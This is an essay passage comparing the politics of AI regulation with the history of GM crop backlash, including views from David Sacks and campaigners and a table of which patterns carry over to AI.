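The EU had a strict law on GM crops six years before GM soybeans arrived, but it didn't prevent the revolt against them. After mad cow disease, many people did not trust the officials who applied the law. Binding rules are more likely to help if the regulator has a good record and can visibly refuse a product.

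David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, draws the opposite lesson. He accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US state offices that issue driving licences and have a reputation for slow service. The former FDA official Henry Miller similarly argued that special rules for GM crops raise costs and suggest that the crops are unusually dangerous. American GM companies did sell far more seed under light rules than they could in Europe, but they benefited because most shoppers did not know they were eating GM food. AI companies cannot count on that, because almost everyone has heard of their products.

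Campaigners tend to learn to put pressure on an industry's weakest link. Harrison also advised them to talk about injustice more than abstract risk, to ally with artists who object to AI companies' use of their work, and not to sabotage chip production. Samin worried that loud and inaccurate claims would discredit the cause with politicians. The GM campaign suggests that false claims can succeed, since Arpad Pusztai's rat study helped drive GM food off British shelves. But supermarkets only had to remove an ingredient, while a government writing AI safety rules needs to know which precautions work. Samin's warning therefore matters more for people who want good rules than for those who just want to stop the technology.

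In Seed World's *Will the Public Accept Gene-Edited Foods?*, a sociologist advises developers to build trust rather than just seek acceptance. For AI companies, that would mean addressing worries about jobs, electricity and control as well as safety. The advice is sound but costly. Monsanto could have labelled its soybeans without changing them, but an AI company that promised to protect jobs might have to give up some of its most valuable sales.

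### How far each pattern carries over

The grades below depend on whether AI meets the condition that made each pattern matter for GM food.

| Pattern | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies ask for rules, then resist them | Yes, for OpenAI; partly for Anthropic | OpenAI turned against prior approval as powerful models came closer, while Anthropic has supported some binding rules |
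| An incident discredits self-policing | Partly | Precautions have failed and officials have responded, but outsiders struggle to find failures themselves |
| Companies treat worry as ignorance | Yes | Some executives blame poor messages, though young people who use AI heavily are among the most worried |
| Benefits and risks fall on different people | Partly | This is true of data centres, but chatbot users benefit directly |
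| One company's conduct taints all | Partly | Customers can switch brands, but towns and lawmakers may treat companies alike |
| A patchwork of local rules drives companies to seek common ones | Yes | Developers want national rules, though these could be weaker than the states' rules |
| Unrelated events trigger a revolt | Partly | Old grievances affect local disputes over data centres, but no outside scandal has turned the country against AI |
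| A few buyers can shut out the product | No | Users are numerous, and most businesses can change developers more easily than they can give up AI |
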